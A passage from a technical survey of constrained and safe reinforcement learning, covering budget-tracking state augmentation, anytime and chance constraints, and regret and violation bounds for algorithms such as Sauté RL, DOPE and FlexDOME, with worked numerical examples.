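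For example, suppose a shortcut adds 3 to the return but has a 0.1% chance of overspending, which incurs the penalty once. With $n = 200$, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. It avoids the shortcut only if $n$ exceeds about 3,000. If a safe policy exists in a finite task with finitely many states, actions and costs, some penalty is large enough, but to choose it the designer has to know how small the probability of overspending can be. With continuous actions, that probability can be arbitrarily small, and there may be no finite penalty that works.

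Very large penalties can also interfere with training. In a test on balancing a double pendulum, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories with unusually high costs, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced new ones. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1.

The method works as a wrapper around the environment, so designers can use it with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic) on a pendulum swing-up task. None of the policies exceeded the budget in testing, whereas Lagrangian methods and CPO did on some trajectories. They tested each policy on 100 trajectories, which is too few to establish safety with probability one, because a policy that overspends on 1% of trajectories has a 37% chance of staying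 within budget on all 100. On a harder Safety Gym task, a few trajectories exceeded the budget.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to text generation. Each token is an action, a separate model assigns costs to harmful text, and the state tracks the remaining budget. Their system, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations at a time and heavily penalises those that exhaust the budget or seem likely to. They prove that an optimal policy under an infinite penalty is almost surely safe, but InferenceGuard's search tries only a limited number of continuations. With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

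### Raising the budget gradually

An agent trained with Sauté RL may still exceed its budget while it learns. The follow-up paper *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents Simmer, a method meant to reduce these violations. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that training with a smaller budget usually caused a smaller burst of cost at the start, so Simmer begins with a strict budget and raises it toward the target. Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, the designer can change it without changing the policy's inputs.

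Researchers have tested two ways to adjust the agent's budget, PI Simmer and Q Simmer. PI Simmer compares recent costs with a planned schedule of budgets, then adjusts the current budget based on the latest gap and the sum of past gaps. Q Simmer uses a small reinforcement learner to choose whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. The learner earns a reward for lowering the budget after the agent overspends and for raising it when the agent has budget to spare.

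On the pendulum task with an almost-sure constraint, both versions of Simmer produced fewer over-budget trajectories than training at the full budget throughout. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer but needs a sensible schedule in advance. Neither prevented an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

In experiments on Safety Gym tasks with expected-cost constraints, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. It earned returns similar to those of PID Lagrangian, a baseline that adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, and generally had lower costs both during and after training. Simmer needs more training data, however, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. The schedule also does not make training reliable. On one task, in which a robot pushes an object, some runs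 ended with a return of about 15 and others with about 5.

### Does an expected-cost budget need the extra variable?

In the Simmer paper, Sootla and colleagues argue that tracking the remaining budget is often crucial for expected-cost constraints too. They illustrate this with two paths that cross inside a hazard. Both paths are within budget, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing may exceed it, so its next move has to depend on how it got there. Their argument seems to contradict the theorem that a stationary randomised policy can match the expected reward and cost of any other policy.

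An example shows when each claim holds. Suppose a robot has a budget of 4 units and has used either 1 or 3 of them, with equal probability, when it reaches a crossing. From there, a risky route earns a reward of 5 and uses 3 units, while a careful route earns a reward of 2 and uses 1 unit.

| Policy at the crossing | Average reward | Average cost | Trajectories over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky after spending 1, careful after spending 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0% |
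| Flip a coin | 3.5 | 4 | 25% |
| Always careful | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Under an expected-cost constraint, the coin flip is as good as tracking. Under an almost-sure constraint, a robot that doesn't track its accumulated cost must always be careful, which lowers its reward from 3.5 to 2. The same is true under an expected-cost constraint if the designer forbids randomisation, because taking the risky route every time would incur an average cost of 5. So the robot needs the extra variable if the limit applies to individual trajectories, and the variable can also help if the policy must be deterministic.

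If the task has a fixed length, or reward and cost have different discount factors, the policy may also need to depend on time. But it doesn't need the remaining budget, because the visit probabilities at each step determine both the expected reward and the expected cost.

But the theorem only establishes that a good memoryless policy exists, and training may not find it. In Simmer's pendulum experiments with an expected-cost constraint, a Lagrangian version of PPO had trouble converging, whereas the average cost of the same algorithm with the extra variable almost never exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the variable helps because it lets the agent track its costs throughout the episode. However, they used default settings and only three training runs, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve the version without the variable.

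A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals under a cost budget of 25. Some versions limited the expected cost, and others limited the expected excess, the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget.

| Constraint | Tracks the budget | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
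|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Expected cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Expected excess | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Expected excess | Yes, with varied starting budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

With an expected-cost constraint, tracking made almost no difference, as the theorem suggests. The large reduction in overspending came from changing the constraint. The experiment didn't test limiting the excess without tracking, so it doesn't show how much tracking contributes to that reduction.

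Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found that subtracting costs without discounting worked much better than the update that divides by $\gamma$, partly because they measure costs without discounting and partly because the division inflates early costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at the first step changes $z$ by about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, so the network's inputs span an enormous range. Sootla and colleagues likewise set the cost discount to 1 in their Sauté RL experiments.

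### Planning under an anytime constraint

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the limit by removing every action that might break it, rather than by adding a penalty. Their agent records its total cost so far, $\bar c$, instead of the remaining budget. The method starts from the pair $(s_0, 0)$ and works forward. At each pair $(s,\bar c)$, it keeps only the actions whose immediate cost cannot push the total over budget, then adds every pair those actions might lead to. The result is an ordinary MDP, which backward induction can solve. Backward induction gives any pair with no permitted action a value of minus infinity, so the agent plans to avoid it. McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting policy is optimal and never needs to randomise.

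An agent that doesn't track its remaining budget can do arbitrarily worse than one that does. Suppose a task has one state, two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can earn $x$ at a cost of 1, or earn nothing at no cost. An agent that doesn't track its budget must always decline, because accepting with any probability could bring the total cost to 2. An agent that does can accept whenever the first step cost 0, so it earns $x/2$ on average, and its advantage grows without limit as $x$ increases.

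#### The knapsack problem

The method can be slow because the number of possible totals may be huge. If the agent can choose whether to incur a cost of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, 15 steps allow $2^{15}$ different totals. In a test with 15 steps and random costs, the exact method took about a minute.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy within the budget is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem, which is itself NP-hard, is a special case. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step, the agent either takes the next item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or leaves it. The budget is the weight limit.

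For example, suppose the weight limit is 10, one item has a value of 12 and a weight of 6, and two others each have a value of 9 and a weight of 5. Under an anytime constraint, the agent should take the two lighter items, for a total value of 18. Under an expected-cost constraint, it can always take the heavy item and add one of the lighter ones 80% of the time, for an average weight of 10 and an average value of 19.2. Randomising lets the agent take fractions of items on average, which makes the problem easy because it can add items in order of value per unit of weight until it reaches the limit. An anytime constraint rules this out because the total weight must stay within the limit on every trajectory.

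With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. However, the exact method is efficient if the number of budgets is fixed and the costs need few digits. For example, whole-number costs from 0 to 10 over 100 steps have at most 1,001 possible totals.

#### Allowing a small overspend

For other problems, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of $\epsilon/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so the rounded total is at most $\epsilon$ below the true total. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within budget, and its true cost never exceeds the budget by more than $\epsilon$. With a budget of 10, nonnegative costs, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, the agent has to distinguish only about 1,000 totals. In their tests, a version that could exceed the budget by up to 10% solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

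A designer who can't accept any overspend can run the same method with a budget of $d - \epsilon$. The policy then stays within $d$, but it may earn much less, because the optimal reward can drop sharply when the budget shrinks slightly. At the fork from the earlier sections, a budget of 2 lets the robot take the slow route and earn 9, while a budget of 1.99 forces it onto the detour, where it earns 6.

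### Certifying the chance of overspending

To handle a chance constraint, the agent must calculate its probability of running out of budget. Lu and Yi do this with a Bellman distributional certificate, an upper bound on that probability. They cut off the trajectory at a step $H$, after which the remaining discounted costs can total only a small amount, and subtract that amount from the budget. They then measure the budget in small units. To preserve safety, they round the starting budget down and each cost up. With a budget of 1, a reserve of 0.05 for later costs and units of 0.1, the agent starts with 9 units, and a discounted cost of 0.23 uses 3 of them. McMahan and Zhu instead round costs down to preserve reward.

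Let $q_h(s,b)$ be the probability that the agent will have run out by step $H$ if it is in state $s$ at step $h$ with $b$ units left. For a policy that chooses action $a$ there,

$$q_h(s,b) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, q_{h+1}\big(s',\ b - w_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $w_h(s,a)$ is the rounded cost. At the end, $q_H(s,b)$ is 1 if $b$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the probability at the start.

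If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner samples the outcome of every state-action pair $n$ times and forms a set of plausible probabilities for each. At every step of the recursion, it uses the plausible probabilities that make overspending most likely. With high probability, the resulting upper bounds on the probability of overspending hold for all the policies under consideration at once, so the learner can compare them using the same samples. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose bound is low enough.

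With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total number of samples required is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return, and $\rho$ is a safety margin on the probability of overspending. Lu and Yi measure the loss against the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at least $\rho$ below the limit. They prove a lower bound that matches this formula up to logarithmic factors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the first term is 4 million per state-action pair and the second is 40,000. Most of the data therefore goes into estimating reward, because errors in the return can be as large as 100, compared with at most 1 for a probability.

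The guarantee requires a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, including dangerous ones. It also requires a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those with acceptable certificates. Both are strong assumptions, and Lu and Yi do not show that such a solver can run efficiently. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies and assumes each action has a limited number of possible outcomes.

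The method was tested on a simulated electricity network with a battery, where the chance of excessive overload could be at most 15%. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, it found the best policy in all 60 trials, for a return of 4.464. A comparison method used Markov's inequality to turn the chance constraint into a stricter limit on expected cost. It returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, but reached a return of 4.455 with a million. With the certificate, the method needed far less data here, but its final return was only about 0.2% higher.

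### Remembering whether a trajectory has failed

For some tasks, the agent needs to remember only whether it has already failed or succeeded. In *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2024) study an agent that must, with at least a required probability, reach a goal within a time limit without first entering an unsafe state. They add a variable with three values (failed, still trying and succeeded) that stays fixed after failure or success. The probability of success is then the expected value of a final reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the chance constraint becomes a linear constraint on the occupancy measure of the enlarged state.

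In their example, half of all trajectories pass through an unsafe state before the agent makes its only choice, which is between reaching the goal and collecting a reward of 1. The required success probability is 0.4. An agent that remembers what happened always takes the reward after a failure, and otherwise heads for the goal 80% of the time. It succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and earns $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. An agent without memory must head for the goal 80% of the time in both cases, so it earns only 0.2. (The paper gives 0.1, but this agent takes the reward on a fifth of all trajectories.)

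After a failure, the chance constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid further harm on that trajectory, just as it didn't limit how far the robot at the fork could exceed its budget.

Ni and Kamgarpour also address safety during training. Their learner starts with a policy whose success probability exceeds the requirement by a known margin. It then maximises

$$\text{expected reward} + \eta \log(\text{success probability} - \text{required probability}),$$

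where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the success probability approaches the requirement, which pushes the learner away from the limit. The learner also estimates how far it is from the limit and takes steps small enough not to cross it.

Under the paper's assumptions, every policy the method runs meets the chance constraint with high probability, although individual trajectories may still fail. To come within about $\epsilon$ of the best reward, apart from any loss due to the limited range of policies it can represent, the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is a million trajectories before constant and logarithmic factors. The paper includes no experiments, so it remains unclear whether the method is practical.

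### Tasks that never restart

Tracking can also help when an agent runs continuously and must keep its long-run average cost per step at or below $d$. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add a variable for the accumulated overspend, $z_{t+1} = z_t + c(s_t,a_t) - d$, which falls when a step costs less than $d$. An infinite penalty would be unsuitable here, since a temporary overspend is acceptable and large penalties make the values hard to estimate. They use a bounded one:

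$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}).$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero when there is no overspend. As the overspend $z$ grows, $\Phi$ rises quadratically, as $\Lambda z^2/(2W)$, until $z$ reaches $W$, and then linearly with slope $\Lambda$. Its slope acts as a penalty weight on cost, which increases with $z$ up to that point. For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm sets $W = \sqrt{T}$ and $\Lambda = 2/\xi$, where $\xi$ is a known safety margin that some policy achieves. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\xi = 0.1$, the weight is 10 at $z = 50$ and reaches its maximum of 20 at $z = 100$. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal multiplier is at most $1/\xi = 10$, so the weight can rise high enough to discourage further overspending.

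A Lagrangian method also adjusts a penalty rate, but each adjustment changes the reward function the agent is learning from. Here the reward function is fixed, and the penalty rate changes only because the state does. The intermediate terms in the penalties also cancel when added up, so the total modified reward is the total original reward minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$. To do well on the modified task, the agent must therefore earn a high reward and finish with little or no overspend.

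Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and constraint violation both grow as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. This is the best possible rate in $T$ when an algorithm controls both. The violation is a net total, so steps under the limit offset steps over it, and the agent may still exceed the limit by a large amount for a while.

The learner must know the reward and cost functions, the margin, and limits on how much long-run values differ between states. The environment must also be weakly communicating, meaning the agent can travel between all states except those it is bound to leave for good. This excludes the earlier example of a robot that could stay in its workshop forever but could never return after leaving. The running time is polynomial but grows as $T^{5/2}$, so a run ten times as long takes about 300 times as much computation.

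### The price of tracking

Each additional budget needs its own variable. In a method that stores a value for every state, three budgets with 100 levels each multiply the number of states by a million. But the agent doesn't necessarily need a million times as much data. If it knows the cost function, it can calculate how the budget changes and only has to learn the original transition probabilities.

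A neural network can take each budget as one more input. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a car with separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them. With 15 units in each budget, the car earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while a version with a single budget earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. Because they varied the starting budgets during training, they could also change the limits afterward without retraining.

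Tracking the remaining budget does not make training safe by itself. The agent can't tell from past costs what an untried action will cost, so tracking doesn't help with the two unknown buttons from the first section. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this problem by learning from recorded data, and uses the remaining budget to rule out actions. The method McMahan and Zhu propose can also rule out unsafe actions, but only once it is known what those actions might cost. They leave open how an agent could learn a policy for an anytime constraint without violating the constraint during training.

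## Can a learner keep every episode within budget when the environment is unknown?

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can still keep the expected cost of every episode within budget, with high probability, if its designers give it a safe policy to start from. Theorists have proved this for problems with finitely many states and actions. The agent runs the safe policy first and adopts other policies only when its data show that they are within budget too. Without a safe policy, the agent may exceed the budget at first, and the known guarantees limit only the total excess across episodes.

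The agent learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. In episode $k$ the agent runs the policy $\pi_k$, whose expected total cost is $J_c(\pi_k)$.

### Net and strong violation

There are two ways to add up overspending across episodes:

$$\text{net violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{strong violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d,\ 0\big).$$

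Suppose the budget is 1 unit per episode and the learner alternates between policies that use 0 and 2 units. The net violation returns to zero after every second episode, but the strong violation grows by 1 every two episodes and reaches 500 after 1,000.

A Lagrangian method can behave this way at the fork from the earlier sections. Near the optimal multiplier of 1.5, tiny changes can switch the robot between the detour and the slow route. Its average reward is then 7.5, the best possible within budget, so its regret is zero as well. Efroni and colleagues therefore define a strong version of regret too, which counts only the episodes that earn less than the best policy within budget. For this robot, strong regret grows by 1.5 every two episodes.

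Both kinds of violation use expected costs. If the robot instead tosses a coin between the two routes in each episode, every policy it runs has an expected cost of exactly 1. Its strong violation after 1,000 episodes is zero, although about 500 trajectories have cost 2. "Zero violation" in this literature usually means only that the expected cost of each episode's policy is at most $d$, even if individual trajectories exceed it. The guarantee can also fail, with a small probability $\delta$ that the designer chooses, and it then puts no limit on how far the agent exceeds the budget.

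Some researchers use "zero constraint violation" to describe only the final policy. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) tighten the constraint slightly during learning so that the resulting policy meets the original one. But their learner gets its data from a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, including dangerous ones, so this is not safe exploration.

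### What the agent knows after $n$ visits

After trying action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ a total of $n$ times, the agent can estimate each transition probability by the fraction of tries that led to $s'$. Call this estimate $\hat p$. The confidence interval in *DOPE* has the radius

$$\beta_t(s,a,s') = \sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

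The logarithm $L$ makes the intervals wide enough that, with high probability, they contain the true transition probabilities for every state, action, step and episode at once. The transition probabilities that fit inside all the intervals form the confidence set.

These intervals narrow slowly. Suppose a tenth of the robot's detours have led into the hazard zone and $L = 18$, which is about right for three states, two actions, six steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.01$. After 100 detours, the radius is above 1, so the interval includes every possible probability. After 10,000 detours, the radius is about 0.034, so the interval runs from roughly 0.066 to 0.134.

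To plan with a confidence set, the agent needs a larger version of the linear program over occupancy measures. If the transition probabilities may vary, the flow equations contain products of two unknowns, $p_t(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu_t(s,a)$. Efroni and colleagues treat each product as a single variable, $z_t(s,a,s')$, the probability that the agent is in $s$, takes $a$ and arrives in $s'$. The confidence intervals then become linear constraints:

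$$(\hat p - \beta_t)\sum_{y} z_t(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_t(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\hat p + \beta_t)\sum_{y} z_t(s,a,y).$$

Solving this extended program selects a policy and a set of plausible transition probabilities together. The program has $S$ times as many variables as the original, so with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the number rises from 20,000 to 2 million. Methods that keep a separate count for every state, action and step are practical only for small problems, but SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, applies similar ideas to continuous control.

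### Optimism alone

Before each episode, OptCMDP, one of the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analyse, sets each reward to the top of its confidence interval and each cost to the bottom. It then solves the extended program, whose solution also uses the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set.

As long as the intervals contain the true values, the best policy within budget satisfies this relaxed constraint. The policy that OptCMDP picks therefore has a predicted reward at least as high as the true optimum. If it earns less than the optimum, the prediction was wrong about state-action pairs that the agent visited, and those visits narrow the intervals. The error at the $n$th visit to a pair is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the sum $1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt n$ is about $2\sqrt n$, so the total regret grows as $\sqrt K$.

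The same argument covers overspending. The predicted cost is at most $d$, and the actual cost can exceed it only by the errors at the visited pairs. With high probability, both the strong regret and the strong violation are at most of order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK},$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$. (The published bound lacks the factor $\sqrt A$, which Bai and colleagues believe is a typo.) With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average violation per episode falls to a tenth.

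OptCMDP assumes that a safe policy exists but does not need to be given one. However, it underestimates how much of the budget untried actions will use, so it may far exceed the budget in early episodes.

Efroni and colleagues also analyse two Lagrangian algorithms, which are faster because each update solves an ordinary MDP. They could bound only the net violation for these algorithms. They attribute this weaker result to the known convergence guarantees for this kind of optimisation and leave open whether a stronger bound is possible.

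### Pessimism about cost

To avoid overspending, the agent has to assume the worst about cost instead. That includes how often it will reach costly states, as well as what each action costs. The value difference lemma, which Yu and colleagues use in their analysis, gives the effect of errors in the transition probabilities on the expected cost. For true transition probabilities $p$ and assumed ones $\tilde p$,

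$$J_c(\pi; p) - J_c(\pi; \tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t \sum_{s'} \big(p_t(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - \tilde p_t(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the expected remaining cost from $s'$ under the true probabilities. This remaining cost is at most $H$, so errors in the probabilities can change the expected cost by at most $H$ times their total size. The agent can allow for them by adding a surcharge to the cost of each action, in proportion to $H$ and to the width of the confidence intervals.

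In 2021, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, used such a surcharge in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The designers supply a safe policy $\pi_0$ and its expected cost, which is below the budget by a safety margin $\xi$. (An extension removes the need to know the cost.) OptPess-LP replaces each estimated cost $\hat c$ with

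$$\hat c + (1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}},$$

where $Z$ is again a logarithm. A policy is certified if its expected cost, calculated with these inflated costs and the estimated transition probabilities, is at most $d$. With high probability, every certified policy really is within budget. Among the certified policies, the algorithm runs the one with the highest optimistic reward, which it finds with the ordinary linear program.

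#### Why the first episodes follow the safe policy

At first the surcharge on every action is larger than $HS$, so the agent cannot certify any policy, including $\pi_0$, and must rely on its designers' assurance that $\pi_0$ is safe. It runs $\pi_0$ repeatedly, which reduces the surcharge on the actions that $\pi_0$ takes. Once the inflated cost of $\pi_0$ falls below $d - \xi/2$, halfway between its true cost and the budget, the agent starts to choose among all certified policies. These include policies close to $\pi_0$, because a small change in the action probabilities changes the inflated cost only slightly.

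The certified set then grows as the agent explores. For example, suppose $\pi_0$ leaves 1 unit of the budget unused even at inflated costs, and switching to an untried action would add a surcharge of 40 units. The agent can take that action with probability $1/40$. After 100 tries, the surcharge has fallen to 4, so the agent can take the action a quarter of the time. After 1,600 tries, the surcharge is 1, and the agent can take the action every time. Reaching that point takes about 3,200 episodes if the agent always explores as much as it can.

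#### What a smaller margin costs

The best policy often uses the whole budget, so adding anything to its estimated cost pushes the estimate over the limit. If the inflated estimate exceeds the budget $d$ by $e$, mixing the policy with $\pi_0$ at a weight of $e/(e+\xi)$ on $\pi_0$ brings the cost back to $d$, ignoring any inflation of $\pi_0$'s own cost. With $e = 0.5$, that weight is 20% for a margin $\xi$ of 2 and 33% for a margin of 1. The mixture can lose up to $H$ times this weight in reward. OptPess-LP adds a bonus to the reward of uncertain actions that is larger than the amount added to their cost by a factor of order $H/\xi$. Without this bonus, the inflated cost estimates could stop the agent from exploring.

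This bonus brings the margin into the regret bound, which is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\xi,\ \xi^2)},$$

again ignoring logarithms. Halving the margin doubles the first term. The agent then needs four times as many episodes to bring that term's contribution to the average regret down to the same level. The second term, which doesn't grow with $K$, quadruples if the margin was 1 or less and doubles if it was 2 or more.

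Some dependence on the margin is probably unavoidable. Bai and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn a final policy that stays within budget. The bound grows as $1/\xi^2$, where the margin $\xi$ measures how strictly some policy can satisfy the constraint. This corresponds to the factor of $1/\xi$ in the regret of OptPess-LP, though in a different setting.

### A second dose of optimism

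*DOPE* published the first experiments on OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for very long stretches. The DOPE algorithm makes the same assumptions but solves the extended program, so it is optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Favourable transition probabilities can make a policy appear to use less of the budget than it does, so DOPE preserves the pessimism by setting the surcharge to cover the difference between the probabilities it chose and the true ones. It keeps the zero-violation guarantee and reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

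Yu and colleagues later found a small flaw in the proof, which requires that the surcharge not rise as data accumulate. DOPE's surcharge can rise because its intervals depend on the estimated probabilities, so a single surprising outcome can widen the intervals. They fixed this by using a slightly larger surcharge that depends only on the number of visits.

Their own algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the main part of DOPE's surcharge, and with it the regret bound, by a factor of order $\sqrt H$. DOPE allows for a transition error to change the remaining cost by the full $H$ at every step. But the remaining cost can't be that uncertain at every step, because an episode's total cost can't exceed $H$. Yu and colleagues prove that the variances of the estimated remaining cost, added over an episode, average at most $2H^2$, whereas DOPE's assumption allows $H^3$. For 30 steps, these bounds are 1,800 and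 27,000.

Even without a constraint, any algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. When the margin is a fixed fraction of $H$, the leading term of the DOPE+ regret bound is within a factor of $\sqrt S$ of this lower bound, which leaves little room for improvement. The gap is larger when the margin is small.

#### Streaming packets to a phone

One experiment in *DOPE* simulates a device that receives media packets from a wireless base station. At each of 10 steps, the device uses either a fast service, which delivers a packet 90% of the time, or a slow one, which does so 10% of the time. Its state is the number of packets in its buffer, from 0 to 20, and the goal is to avoid an empty buffer. Each use of the fast service costs 1. The budget is 5, and the safe policy has an expected cost of 1, which leaves a margin of 4.

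The table compares the three algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows the formula for the initial phase applied to the streaming task.

| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Episodes on the safe policy at the start | Streaming task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\xi$ | $H^4S^3A/\min(\xi,\xi^2)$ | 46 million |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\xi$ | $H^4S^2A/\xi^2$ | 551,000 |
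| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\xi$ | $H^3S^2A/\xi^2$ | 55,000 |

These are upper bounds on orders of magnitude, but OptPess-LP and DOPE ranked the same way in the experiment. Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the safy policy, then slowed to roughly $\sqrt K$. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly at that point. Neither algorithm violated the constraint. OptCMDP's regret slowed soonest because the algorithm was free to exceed the budget, and its strong violation was large.

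A smaller task gave similar results. It has three states in a circle, and at each step the agent can stay in its state at a cost of 1 or move to the next one at no cost. Each episode lasts 6 steps and has a budget of 3. This task also allowed a comparison with AlwaysSafe, an earlier method that works only if the safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest. AlwaysSafe never violated the constraint, but its regret was still growing faster than $\sqrt K$ when the experiment ended.

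The experiments also included safe policies with different expected costs. Less cautious policies led to somewhat lower regret, even though their smaller margin raises the regret bound. This is probably because they earn more reward during the initial phase, a gain not reflected in the bound, which counts the greatest possible loss for those episodes.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified version of the three-state task, with 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes. Over five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm violated the constraint. However, the regret bound for DOPE+ includes a second term of order $H^5S^3A/\xi^2$. Even if the margin $\xi$ were 30, its largest possible value, the leading term would exceed this second term only after about 4 million episodes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the smaller surcharge helps, but it was too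 short to test the predicted rate.

### Learning without a safe policy

Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual, a Lagrangian method for when designers know the expected cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. It tightens the budget in episode $k$ by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. The agent exceeds the budget at first, then stays far enough under it in later episodes to offset most of the excess, so its net violation stays below a constant however long it runs. The strong violation has no such bound, because episodes under budget don't offset those over it.

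In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) present FlexDOME, which addresses the strong violation. FlexDOME also tightens the budget, by an amount $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/6}$, and adds two terms to the Lagrangian to prevent oscillation. One term rewards the policy for randomness and the other discourages large multipliers. With a reward for randomness, the robot at the fork changes its route probabilities gradually, and the multiplier can settle at a value where the robot mixes the two routes.

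After an initial period, Zuo and colleagues bound the violation in episode $k$ by

$$\max\Big(\text{learning error}_k + \frac{4H}{\xi}\,\tau_k - \epsilon_k,\ \ 0\Big),$$

where $\tau_k = k^{-1/6}$ is the weight on the two extra terms and $\xi$ is a margin that some unknown policy achieves. If $\epsilon_k$ is at least as large as the other two quantities, the episode adds nothing to the strong violation. They choose the rates so that this eventually happens. OptPess-PrimalDual only needs the sum of its $\epsilon_k$ to offset the sum of the errors, which is why its guarantee is weaker.

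FlexDOME's resulting strong violation is constant apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier Lagrangian methods whose policies converge individually, without averaging, had strong violation bounds that grew as $K^{0.93}$ or $K^{6/7}$. However, FlexDOME's strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$, because a tighter budget lowers the reward in every episode. Halving its average regret may take 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt K$.

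FlexDOME needs no safe policy, but the designer must supply a value for $\xi$, which limits how high the multiplier can go. The constant in the violation bound can also be very large. In the proof, the agent can overspend by up to $H$ in each episode of the initial period, whose length grows at least as fast as $H^9$. The paper's experiments use five-step episodes, for which $H^9$ is about 2 million before other factors are included.

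Those experiments used randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and one constraint. Over five runs, FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero in each episode, while an ordinary Lagrangian method and a more recent competitor oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed budget, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the competitor. FlexDOME oscillated too when Zuo and colleagues removed the terms that prevent oscillation. They also multiplied $\epsilon_k$ by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical value was too conservative, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

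### Choosing between the safe policy and an experiment

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extended zero violation to agents with several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy efficiency. The designer assigns a weight to each objective, and the algorithm, CSTRL, looks for a policy within budget that suits those weights. The policy should also be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy within budget does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

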